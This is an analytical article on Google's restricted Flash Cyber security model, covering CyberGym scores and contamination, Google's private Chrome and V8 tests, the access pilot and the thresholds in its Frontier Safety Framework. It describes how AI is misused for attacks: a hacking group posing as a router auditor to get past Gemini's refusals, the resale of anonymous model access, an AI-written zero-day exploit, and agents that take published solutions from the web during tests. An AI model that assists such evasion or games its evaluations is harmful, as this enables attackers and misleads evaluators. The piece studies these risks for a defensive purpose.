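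This is weak evidence that there was no effect. GPT-4.1 solved only eight of the 142 newer tasks, compared with about 14 expected from its rate on the older tasks, and with numbers this small, the test could miss a substantial effect. Shi and colleagues ran the same check on the later benchmark, with similar results. Opus 4.5 did equally well on older and newer flaws, while GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The check can't be repeated on CyberGym with the latest models because its newest flaw dates from April 2025, and a model whose training data extends beyond that month could have seen all of the flaws.

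Capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into a specially prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, give more cause for concern. *CTFusion* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on live competitions, whose challenges nobody has seen before. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older public collection but only 6.3% of the live ones. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the average success rate fell by 29% once the researchers removed 71 cases of memorisation. That drop is smaller than the one between old and live challenges, so some of the difference between old and live may reflect harder competitions.

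A model is unlikely to reproduce a CyberGym answer exactly from memory, because the answer is a file, often hundreds of bytes long. The fix is much easier to memorise, since the median fix changes seven lines in one file. Those lines show where the flaw is and what triggers it, so a model that has memorised them is close to taking the test at Level 3 instead of Level 1.

The overlap is unusually direct for Flash Cyber because Google also used OSS-Fuzz to train it. Popa and Flynn do not say whether Google excluded the CyberGym tasks from training. Google could easily have done so, because it runs OSS-Fuzz and the list of tasks is public. But even without those tasks, the model would have practised on the same type of flaw in many of the same projects. That practice is useful for C and C++ code, but it would raise the model's CyberGym score more than its ability to find other kinds of flaw.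 Popa and Flynn evidently take contamination seriously, since they point out that the flaws in their private Chrome test had never been public.

An agent with internet access could also look up the answer during the test. In the capture-the-flag research, web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its answers came from published solutions. The agent in the MNG example could install software, so it may have had some network access. Google does not say what network access CodeMender had.

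### From 22% to 97%

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full set, 17.9%. GPT-5, when allowed to reason at length before acting, later scored 22.0% on the 300-task subset. A web page also titled *CyberGym* lists Anthropic's later results: 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Flash Cyber's score in July matched the best score from three months earlier.

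By then, the leading scores no longer came from the model developers. In mid-August, an agent from the Chinese security company Sangfor led the public ranking with 93.1%, ahead of Fudan's Whitzard and agents from Microsoft and the cloud security company Wiz. Two weeks later, *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) reported a score of 97% for an agent from the security company TrendAI, leaving about 45 tasks unsolved.

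depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that such scores have stopped being informative. The company, which sells security software and has built a competing benchmark for its own use, looked into tasks that agents had apparently failed. Some of the failures came from the test itself, for instance because the description did not match the patch. The difference between 90% and 95% may therefore show how well a company has tuned its agent to CyberGym, and not how well the agent would do elsewhere.

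The original paper lends this some support. If the filter's 96% precision holds for the whole set, about 60 tasks have inadequate descriptions. TrendAI's agent failed only about 45 tasks, so it must have solved some of those 60. It may have been good enough to solve them without a useful description, or it may have benefited from tuning or contamination. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

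### Open-weight models and what CyberGym can still show

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's permission. Whitzard, an agent built on it, scored 91.2% less than a month after Google's announcement, eight percentage points above Google's restricted Flash Cyber. Whitzard's result is largely due to its harness, because DeepSeek's own score for the model was lower than Google's for Flash Cyber, though Google's score also depends on a harness.

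A CyberGym score of 83% therefore no longer shows that a model can do something the public cannot already do. Google may still have been right to restrict Flash Cyber, because its stated concern was that the model could help attackers, and a test that ends with a crash is weak evidence of how well a model writes working exploits. On ExploitGym, which does require exploits, The Decoder lists the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber at 39.5% and GPT-5.5 at 25.95%. That lead of more than 13 points compares with less than four on CyberGym. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) led with the result on the harder test.

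CyberGym also understates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in security work generally. On an index of cyber capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

CyberGym is still useful for comparing harnesses that run the same model, or for checking whether a new version of an agent is worse than the last. To learn whether a model can do the whole job Google describes, a buyer would need a test like CyberGym-E2E. Its 920 tasks come with no description of the flaw, and the agent must find it, trigger it and write a patch that passes the project's own tests. With $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 completed all three steps on 65.9% of tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43.8% and Opus 4.6 on 37.9%. When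 Shi and colleagues supplied the triggering input and the crash report, all three models successfully patched more than 80% of the flaws. Most of the difficulty was in finding a flaw, the step that CyberGym's descriptions make easier. The researchers also noticed that a few successful patches only added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying mistake in place.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) addresses two more of CyberGym's weaknesses by using newer flaws and running every model in the same harness. In one part, models must produce an input that triggers a flaw without being given a description of it. In the other, they must write a patch. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% and GLM 5.3 scored 72.1%, but the benchmark has 116 tasks, so that gap could easily be chance. The scores also depend on how often a model refuses, because Vals AI counts refusals as failures.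 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary form and 74.6% with the access that Anthropic grants to verified security users. The ranking includes several of Google's mainline Flash models but not Flash Cyber.

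## Google's private tests and reports of use

Google also tested Flash Cyber on browser code in three ways that outsiders cannot repeat. The tests measure how well the model finds flaws, but not how well it patches them. Popa and Flynn say Google ran these tests without safety guardrails, so the version partners receive may refuse some requests that the tested version accepted.

### Hard flaws in Chrome and Safari

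Google's Big Sleep team built one of the tests. Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind developed it with Project Zero, a Google group that hunts for such flaws. Big Sleep's first real-world find was a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* says the team reported the flaw in early October 2024 and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, says Big Sleep used a lead from Google's threat analysts to find a later SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about.

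The team tests Flash Cyber on critical, hard-to-find flaws in very complex codebases such as Chrome and Apple's Safari. Popa and Flynn say the team built the test independently, which presumably means that the people who trained the model did not choose the tasks. That is a useful safeguard, although both groups work for Google.

Google reports that Flash Cyber "significantly surpassed" both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. It shows the success rates in a chart but does not say in the text how many flaws the test contains, so outsiders cannot estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance. Flash Cyber is based on 3.5 Flash, so its lead over the newer 3.6 Flash suggests that security training helped more with this work than one round of general improvement.

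Another possible explanation is that some of 3.6 Flash's failures were refusals. The model launched with stronger safeguards against cyber misuse, as Help Net Security reported, and Google does not say whether it switched these off for the test.

Press reports conflict on whether the Big Sleep test included a competitor's model. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Gemini with cheaper models and a bug-hunter* (2026) and The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* both say that Flash Cyber also beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the test. Popa and Flynn's text mentions only Google's own models, and a caption in The Decoder's article says that only the CyberGym comparison included competitors. But Google published a count for Opus 4.6 on V8, so the caption is wrong about at least that test, and Opus 4.6 may well have been in the Big Sleep test too.

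### Undisclosed flaws in Chrome's commits

Google also evaluated Flash Cyber on the system that scans new commits to Chrome. Suppose a programmer adds the album import tool to the photo server described earlier, and the new code copies captions without checking their length. Checking the commit is easier than searching a whole codebase because the model can start from the changed lines. But those lines may look harmless by themselves, and the model may have to read the older upload code to detect that a check is missing.

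Popa and Flynn report a "significant uplift" over 3.5 Flash and again give the success rates in a chart. They add that the vulnerabilities had not been publicly disclosed, which kept the test free of contamination. CyberGym lacks this protection because its flaws were all public. If Flash Cyber had mostly learned old bugs in training, it should have had little advantage over 3.5 Flash on undisclosed ones. This makes the Chrome result better evidence of skill than the CyberGym score, even though Google has published much less about the Chrome test.

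The protection is stronger for Anthropic's models than for Google's, because Google holds private reports about Chrome's flaws and would have had to keep those out of its training data too. Popa and Flynn say the test was also free of contamination for Gemini, but do not explain how Google ensured this. Google also trains its models on Chromium, so Flash Cyber may have learned how that code is organised and which mistakes its programmers tend to make. That knowledge would help much less with other software, such as a bank's payment system.

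Google does not say whether the test included harmless commits. If every commit in the test contained a flaw, a model that flagged everything could score well, but it would not be useful in a real project, where nearly all commits are harmless.

### Counting flaws in V8

V8 is the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages. It runs code from any site a user visits, which makes its flaws valuable to attackers. Google gave three models the same number of calls and counted the distinct issues each one found that Google could confirm.

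| Model | Unique confirmed issues | Flash Cyber's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Cyber | 55 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 | 8 issues (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 19 issues (53%) |

Flash Cyber found 55 issues, 10 of which (18%) both of the other models missed. At least one of those models found each of the remaining 45. Since 3.5 Flash found 47 issues in total, at least two of them were issues that Flash Cyber, its fine-tuned version, missed.

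Together, the three models found between 57 and 93 different issues. The total would be 93 if 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.6 had no findings in common. Flash Cyber found between 59% and 96% of the combined total. If its share is near the lower end, a customer would gain a lot by running several models. Google could narrow the range by publishing how many findings the models had in common. Nobody knows how many flaws V8 contains, so the counts can't be used to calculate what share of them any model finds.

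The comparison with 3.5 Flash is the best published estimate of the security training's effect, because Flash Cyber is the same model with that training added. But Flash Cyber's lead of eight issues could be due to chance. If it found 20 issues that 3.5 Flash missed, and missed 12 that 3.5 Flash found, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Given Google's figures, the fewest issues that only one of the two models could have found is 12, split 10 to two. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The lead over Opus 4.6 is much harder to explain by chance. Popa and Flynn also say that Flash Cyber "consistently" found more unique vulnerabilities than the other two models, which suggests that Google ran more than one such test, but they give figures only for V8.

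They do not say how serious the issues were or how Google confirmed them. A confirmed issue might be a crash with no security consequences or a flaw that lets a website take over the browser. It is also unclear whether the issues were new. The Decoder describes the test as a scan of commits to V8, which would mean the models checked particular changes for mistakes rather than searching the whole engine.

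### Equal calls and unequal costs

In the V8 test, Google gave the models the same number of calls, not the same budget. This puts Flash Cyber at a disadvantage against a more expensive model. If a call to Opus 4.6 cost twice as much, a customer could make twice as many calls to Flash Cyber for the same money. Popa and Flynn say Flash Cyber keeps finding new vulnerabilities as the number of calls grows, so its lead at equal cost would probably be larger than 53%.

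3.5 Flash could do better than Flash Cyber for the same money. Flash Cyber found 17% more issues, so 3.5 Flash is cheaper per issue found if each Flash Cyber call costs over 17% more. If Flash Cyber carries the 50% markup that Google charges on models customers fine-tune themselves, the same money would buy 50% more calls to 3.5 Flash. The original calls to 3.5 Flash found 47 issues, so the extra calls should find at least 23 on average. Only eight of those would have to be issues it had not already found for 3.5 Flash to match Flash Cyber's total.

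Whether 3.5 Flash would find those eight with more calls depends on how often its calls return the same findings. If it had already found nearly everything it could, more calls would add little, and Flash Cyber would be worth a higher price. Counts for each model at two or three numbers of calls would help settle this, but Google's text gives only one count per model, without the number of calls used.

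The two models may also have done different amounts of work in the same number of calls. A model can answer a call after a few seconds or spend an hour reading code and running tools. Flash Cyber's security training may lead it to do more in each call than 3.5 Flash. A customer could want that, but it would mean that some of the additional issues Flash Cyber found came from using more tokens. Google does not report how many tokens each model used.

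### Why Google compared it with Opus 4.6

In July 2026, Opus 4.6 was neither Anthropic's strongest model nor its latest general-purpose one. In a note on the Chrome results, Popa and Flynn say that Google left out more recent competitor models because their built-in guardrails make them refuse the tasks. SiliconANGLE gives a slightly different account, in which newer models perform worse at finding vulnerabilities and Google attributes this to their guardrails. A low score is harder to interpret than a refusal, because guardrails might be limiting the model or it might just be worse at the task.

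The gap between Claude Opus 5.5's two CyberBench scores suggests that guardrails can have a large effect. Counting refusals as failures would have made Flash Cyber look better than it is, so Google was right not to rank it against the refusing models that way.

The remaining comparison models are relatively weak, however. Opus 4.6 was well behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym, so beating Opus 4.6 doesn't show how a model compares with Mythos. Google also tested its own restricted model without guardrails, so the natural comparison was with the restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are meant for vetted security users. Google does not say whether it asked for access to them. The private tests therefore don't support the headlines that called Flash Cyber a rival to Mythos.

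Even the lead over Opus 4.6 may be partly due to the test setup. Google had to run Opus 4.6 itself for the V8 test, and it doesn't say which harness it used. If it used CodeMender, which Google developed around Gemini models, Opus 4.6 may have done worse than it would in a harness built for it. Google also doesn't say whether Opus 4.6 refused any of the tasks.

A refusal matters to a defender who needs the work done. A company that has access to Flash Cyber, but only to the ordinary versions of other models, might reasonably choose Flash Cyber even if a competitor's underlying model is more capable.

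### How Google's own teams use it

Google was already using Flash Cyber to find and fix flaws in Chrome, Android, Cloud, Ads and YouTube, which are some of the largest and most heavily attacked software products in the world. This is some evidence that the model is practical to run on large codebases, because Google's engineers would probably soon stop using a tool that wasted their time.

Popa and Flynn do not say how many flaws the model has found in these products, how many of its patches Google has installed, or what the company's older tools would have caught anyway, so their account is not evidence of how well the model performs. Google also has advantages that an outside customer would lack, since its engineers know the code and can ask the model's developers for help, and it can run the model at cost. A government department with a small security team and 20-year-old software might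 have a very different experience.

Popa and Flynn also cite early feedback from testers at Wiz, Google's cloud-security platform, and in "Cloud CISO Security Engineering", the security engineers under Google Cloud's chief information security officer. Both groups reported a "significant capability improvement" over 3.5 Flash, though neither is an outside customer. Their feedback shows that people other than the model's developers noticed the difference in practice, which better benchmark scores don't guarantee. The post gives no figures from either group and does not describe what they tested.

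### The two-hour search

The most detailed account of the model's use comes from Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team, which looks for flaws in the company's own cloud systems. Within two hours, Flash Cyber found remote code execution flaws in public APIs, which outside programs use to send requests to Google's services. It also found a memory-corruption flaw in a sensitive production service. Popa and Flynn say it "then" generated an exploit, so the two hours may cover only the search.

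The exploit gained remote code execution despite two standard defences. Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR) makes memory addresses unpredictable. Write XOR Execute (W^X) allows each area of memory to hold either data that can change or instructions that can run, but not both at once. In the photo server, W^X would stop instructions hidden in the caption from running. Getting past both usually takes considerable skill.

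Google calls the exploit "100% reliable". Exploits for memory flaws often work only some of the time, because they depend on how memory is arranged. A failed attempt can crash the service and alert its owner, so a reliable exploit is much more useful to an attacker. Popa and Flynn do not say how many times the team ran the exploit.

A single success of this kind is strong evidence that the model can do the work at least sometimes, because a false alarm would not produce a working exploit and the target was a real service. It also demonstrates much more than passing CyberGym, which requires only a crash, and it supports Google's decision to restrict the model.

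It is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. A company is likely to publish its best result, and Popa and Flynn do not say how many searches found nothing. A model that succeeds in 5% of searches has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The post also doesn't say how much the researchers helped, for example by choosing a promising service or steering the model away from unproductive approaches. Two hours could mean one run or hundreds of parallel runs, which would cost very different amounts.

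Popa and Flynn say the team secured its systems "in record time", but they don't say how long the same researchers would have needed with 3.5 Flash or without a model. In September, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* similarly reported that the successor found a critical flaw in under two hours. Google added that such research usually takes months, but didn't explain the estimate.

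Google has not identified the affected services. It had good reason to keep the details private before it fixed the flaws, but without them nobody outside the company can judge how difficult the flaws were to find.

### The missing performance figures

Two days after the launch, TechRepublic pointed out that Google had published no false-positive rates, patch-acceptance rates, regression data or independent tests in production.

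False alarms take up engineers' time. Flash Cyber's 55 confirmed issues in V8 might have come from 60 reports or from 600. At half an hour per false alarm, an engineer would need two and a half hours to dismiss them all in the first case and more than 270 in the second. CodeMender's verification stage should remove most false alarms before anyone sees them, but Google has not published a false-positive rate from before or after that stage.

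Patch acceptance is the share of proposed patches that a project's developers agree to install. Developers may reject a patch that passes every automatic test because it hides the symptom, slows the program down or makes the code harder to maintain. Google says that Flash Cyber is better at patching than its mainline Flash models, but none of the evaluations in the launch post measures patching. CyberGym ends when the agent triggers a flaw, and the private tests measure discovery. The claim therefore rests on Google's own statements, including that the model is fixing flaws in Google's products.

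A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. If the project's tests do not cover the affected feature, the fault may go unnoticed for weeks. Google is well placed to measure regressions because it can count how many of the model's patches its engineers later had to undo or correct.

Independent tests in production were hardly possible in July. Flash Cyber was not part of CodeMender's public preview, and according to TechRepublic, the preview's terms let customers test the agent but not use it in production. TechRepublic also noted that Google had not shown that CodeMender helps outside organisations fix flaws before attackers exploit them, which is the product's main purpose.

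Google has since narrowed some of the gaps in the evidence for the successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber, but has not published equivalent results for 3.5 Flash Cyber. In September, it reported that the newer model produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome as the best commercial models. It also reported that the model had higher recall, the share of real flaws found, than competing models in a test by Wiz. Neither result includes a false-positive or regression rate, because recall doesn't count false alarms and the Chrome ratio doesn't count incorrect patches.

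Google could let outsiders check some of its claims without helping attackers. Walker mentions that it already lists Big Sleep's publicly disclosed discoveries on an issue tracker. A similar list for V8, published after users had installed the fixes, would show how serious each issue was and which of the three models found it.

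## Who could use it and what safeguards Google described

### The July access terms

In July 2026, Google offered Flash Cyber as a limited pilot for governments and "trusted partners", who would use it only through CodeMender. Popa and Flynn wrote that access would begin "soon, expanding over time". They did not define a trusted partner, list the eligible countries or explain how to apply. TechRepublic noted that Google had also published no price or general release date and offered no standalone API, which would have let customers call the model from their own software.

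Many governments attack computer systems as well as defend them, so it matters which ones take part. Popa and Flynn describe the users as "frontline defenders", but they mention no rule that would stop a government from passing the model to its own hackers.

Google has not named any pilot user, and the only testers mentioned in the announcement work for Google. Nothing public indicates that outsiders had access before September, and a later copy of the announcement still has the word "soon". The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) describes even the governments using the successor as unnamed. If the pilot began on the day of the announcement, its users had 43 days with Flash Cyber before Google released a stronger model. If it began later, some may have gone straight to the successor.

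*Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a DeepMind spokesperson confirmed plans to add red-teaming features, which help an organisation attack its own systems to find weaknesses. With these features, the tool would do more of what an attacker does, so Google would need to choose its users even more carefully.

### The case for a head start

Popa and Flynn argue that restricted access gives defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws, while limiting misuse. Equal access would favour attackers, at least for flaws that already exist, because defenders need more time. Suppose thousands of websites run the photo server described earlier, and its maintainers and a criminal group get the same model on the same day. Both soon find the missing length check in the import tool. The criminals can attack as soon as they have a working exploit, but the maintainers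 have to write a patch, test it, publish it and wait for thousands of administrators to install it.

A head start helps defenders only if it lasts longer than patching takes. Viernickel estimated that developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days, and installing it adds more time. Epoch AI's index puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If attackers had to wait for open-weight models to catch up, defenders would have time for several rounds of patches. That still wouldn't protect old routers and industrial equipment that nobody updates.

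Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* argues that giving hospitals or telecommunications services early access also protects the people who rely on them. For example, fixing a flaw in a telephone network protects all its subscribers.

### The exploit Google documented in May 2026

Google already had evidence that criminals were using AI for this kind of work. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 11 May, describes the first zero-day exploit that the group's analysts believe an attacker developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many targets at once. Google reported the flaw to the software's developer, which the analysts think may have prevented the attack.

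The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. The attackers still needed a valid username and password, but those are often for sale.

The analysts have "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though they do not think it was Gemini. They point to the exploit's tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

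The flaw was also unlike most of those in CyberGym, Flash Cyber's public benchmark, which consists mainly of memory errors. The tool's developer had written an exception that wrongly trusted certain requests. It didn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would probably have missed it. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that language models are good at finding such mistakes because they can compare what a developer meant with what the code does. Flash Cyber's CyberGym score is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help someone find a flaw like this.

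The case supports Google's concern about misuse, but it also shows how little one company can do by restricting one model. The criminals managed without Flash Cyber. Other attackers have been experimenting with a plug-in for Anthropic's Claude that draws on more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from a Chinese website. The plug-in gives a general-purpose model examples to consult, which is an easier alternative to the fine-tuning that Google did. Restricting Flash Cyber keeps a better tool from such groups, but they can still use other AI models.

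### The defenders who are left out

The July terms did not mention small organisations or the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. They have the fewest security specialists, so they might gain the most from a model that does a specialist's work. They benefit indirectly when a pilot user finds a flaw in shared software, because everyone who uses that software can install the patch. But this doesn't help a regional hospital with a booking system that its own staff wrote. In September, Google gave software maintainers priority access to the successor, which addressed part of this problem.

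Google said in July that other customers could use CodeMender with its mainline models, but TechRepublic reported that the preview was open only to selected enterprise customers and not for production work. A volunteer project would therefore have had trouble qualifying.

How much these customers lost depends on how much better Flash Cyber is than 3.5 Flash. In the V8 test it found only eight more issues, so a customer with 3.5 Flash might not be much worse off. But if the gap is that small, the restriction is also harder to justify, because criminals can sign up for 3.5 Flash too and get most of the same capability.

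The V8 test may understate the difference between the models, since Google reported "significant" gaps in its other private tests. The ordinary version of 3.5 Flash also has safeguards that may make it refuse to hunt for flaws or write exploits, and Google does not say whether it switched these off for the V8 test. If it did, the public version would find fewer issues than the tested one, and the most important difference between the two products might then be their safeguards rather than their training.

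The value of restricting access also falls as comparable models spread. Less than a month after Google's announcement, an agent built on an open-weight model had a higher CyberGym score than Flash Cyber, though that test does not require a working exploit. Organisations outside the pilot are worst off, because they cannot use the model during the head start and face attackers with similar tools when it ends. For them, the restriction is worthwhile only if Google widens access quickly enough, and its phrase "expanding over time" gives no date.

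Other developers face the same choice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they choose safeguards, because many cyber capabilities can be used for both attack and defense. In September, Flynn promised that Google would work with governments, industry and "open-weight community leaders" on balancing open access and security.

### Google's thresholds for dangerous capabilities

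Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out Google's general procedure for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, was in force when Flash Cyber came out. It defines three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | What it indicates | Defined for cyberattacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the critical level before Google next does a full assessment | Yes |
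| Tracked Capability Level | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | No |
| Critical Capability Level (CCL) | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of severe harm | Yes |

A model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not put a number on "severe". Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so a model could make moderately harmful attacks easier without the framework requiring Google to review its safeguards. The attack that criminals planned in May might have been this kind of attack. Google has said it may add tracked levels for more risks.

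Google can still release a model that reaches the CCL, but it first has to add safeguards and write a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal body then decides whether to approve the release. It can consider how many people will have access, since a small private release is usually less risky than a public one.

That body can also consider what other companies' models already do. If a public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for any single decision, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

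*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a team member at the research institute GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises how little Google discloses about its decisions. The framework does not specify who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts take part. The author contrasts this with Anthropic, which has committed to outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

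### How close the mainline models came

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google tests for the cyber critical capability level (CCL). Google's researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. Working with experts, they estimated how much each step had cost the attackers and how much AI could reduce that cost. They then gave Gemini 3 Pro challenges that required the same skills, such as gathering information about a target, building tools and staying hidden.

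Each challenge in the older set covers one difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, which put it above the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. The newer set simulates whole attacks, in which the model might have to study a network, break into one machine, map the machines behind it and break into another. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in this set.

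Google usually makes between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds, which makes a score of zero more informative. With even a 5% chance of success per attempt, Gemini 3 Pro would almost certainly have solved at least one of the 13 challenges in ten independent attempts at each. The model was good at individual steps but could not yet combine them, and Google's experts concluded that it was below the critical capability level (CCL).

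Google's later model cards, the short documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests, reach the same verdict.

| Model | Date | Basis for the verdict | Cyber alert threshold | Cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Full assessment | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Full assessment | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Comparison with 3.1 Pro and extra cyber tests | Not stated | Not reached |
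| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Comparison with 3.1 Pro and extra cyber tests | Not stated | Not reached |
| Flash Cyber | July 2026 | None published | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Full assessment | Reached | Not reached |

Google relied mostly on its assessment of an older model for 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports no meaningful new capabilities over 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, so Google did further cyber testing on 3.5 Flash and found it below the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeats this reasoning almost word for word.

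Google needed the extra tests because its models had been above the cyber alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes a "safety buffer": while a model is below the alert threshold, Google can assume that models built before its next regular tests will stay below the CCL. Google could no longer make that assumption, and it also found that 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than 3 Pro. But it published no scores from the extra tests on 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash, so outsiders can't tell how far below the CCL those models were.

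Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a full assessment under version 3.1, which also placed that model above the alert threshold and below the CCL. The mainline models therefore seem to have stayed between those two levels through the summer of 2026, though the gap between them could be wide.

### Why the verdict on 3.5 Flash does not settle the matter

Google made Flash Cyber by training 3.5 Flash further in cybersecurity, where Google's models had already reached the alert threshold. The verdict on 3.5 Flash depended partly on the finding that it had no meaningful new cyber capabilities compared with 3.1 Pro. That reasoning may not apply to Flash Cyber, which Popa and Flynn report is a "significant capability improvement" over 3.5 Flash.

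Google DeepMind requires another assessment of a new model version if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Flash Cyber seems to meet the first condition by Google's account. Whether it meets the second depends on how close 3.5 Flash was to the Critical Capability Level (CCL), and Google has not disclosed how close it was.

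Google's framework also allows it to skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. A pilot for selected governments and partners could qualify. Google may therefore have followed its framework without determining whether Flash Cyber had reached the CCL, or it may have done a full assessment and kept the result private.

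Some evidence suggests that Flash Cyber was below the CCL. Google trained it to find, prove and fix flaws in code, but a major attack also requires other skills, such as moving through a network undetected. Flash Cyber wrote an impressive exploit for one of Google's production services, but writing an exploit is only one step in an attack. Gemini 3 Pro had solved most of the single-step challenges and still failed every complete attack.

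However, the CCL concerns how much a model helps human attackers as well as what it can do alone. A skilled group that already knows how to hide in a network might mainly lack a reliable exploit, and a model that supplies one in hours could remove much of the cost of an attack. This is why Google's researchers estimate the cost of each step. Their estimate for Flash Cyber would be more useful to outsiders than another benchmark score.

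Google does not appear to have published a model card for Flash Cyber. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' online documents, recorded an update to Google's list of latest model cards on 7 August. The updated list omitted Flash Cyber but included 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had announced on the same day as Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page also lists no safety report for Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for the next mainline model to get a security version, covers only the mainline model.

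Google could publish a model card for Flash Cyber without helping attackers. The card could state whether the model had reached the alert threshold or the CCL, which Google does in a line or two for its public models. Governments in the pilot may have received this information privately, but organisations deciding whether to apply did not have it.

### Safeguards in the model and safeguards by access

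Google can limit misuse by changing how a model behaves or by controlling who uses it. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that watch for suspicious use and block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the refusals. For 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind strengthened these protections against cyber misuse and trained the model to refuse fewer legitimate requests. In an automated test of borderline prompts, its rate of unjustified refusals was almost the same as 3.5 Flash's. But Google gives no separate figure for security work, where refusals are most likely.

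Refusals work poorly in security because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a hacking group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as an expert in router security and claimed to be auditing a device for flaws that would let someone take control without logging in. A real auditor might write the same prompt, so a model that refused it would also block legitimate work.

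Checking who the user is avoids this problem. A government agency that Google has vetted can ask for an exploit without having to justify the request in its prompt. Access controls also let Google hold a known customer responsible for misuse, which is much harder when anyone can open an account.

These controls can fail in other ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that sell anonymous access to premium AI models, and automated systems that create new accounts when a company closes old ones. Vetting should stop most of this, but an attacker could still steal a login from an approved user. An employee or a partner could also misuse the model without breaking into anything. Popa and Flynn do not mention any check that users own the code they scan, but a strict ownership rule would prevent partners from helping to secure open-source software they use but did not write.

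Offering the model only through CodeMender adds some protection, because Google's servers control the sequence of steps and the tool works on source code. To attack a company whose code is secret, someone would have to obtain that code first or find another way to use the tool. But much of the world's most important software is open source, so an attacker could scan it without stealing anything.

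These safeguards depend on keeping the model itself secure. If someone stole Flash Cyber's weights, the numbers it learned in training, they could run it without CodeMender and train it further to remove any refusals. For models at the cyber CCL, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Measures can include background checks, simulated attacks and round-the-clock response teams. Google considers stronger protection unnecessary for cyber models, partly because defenders could use automation to respond to a theft. It has not said what level of protection Flash Cyber has.

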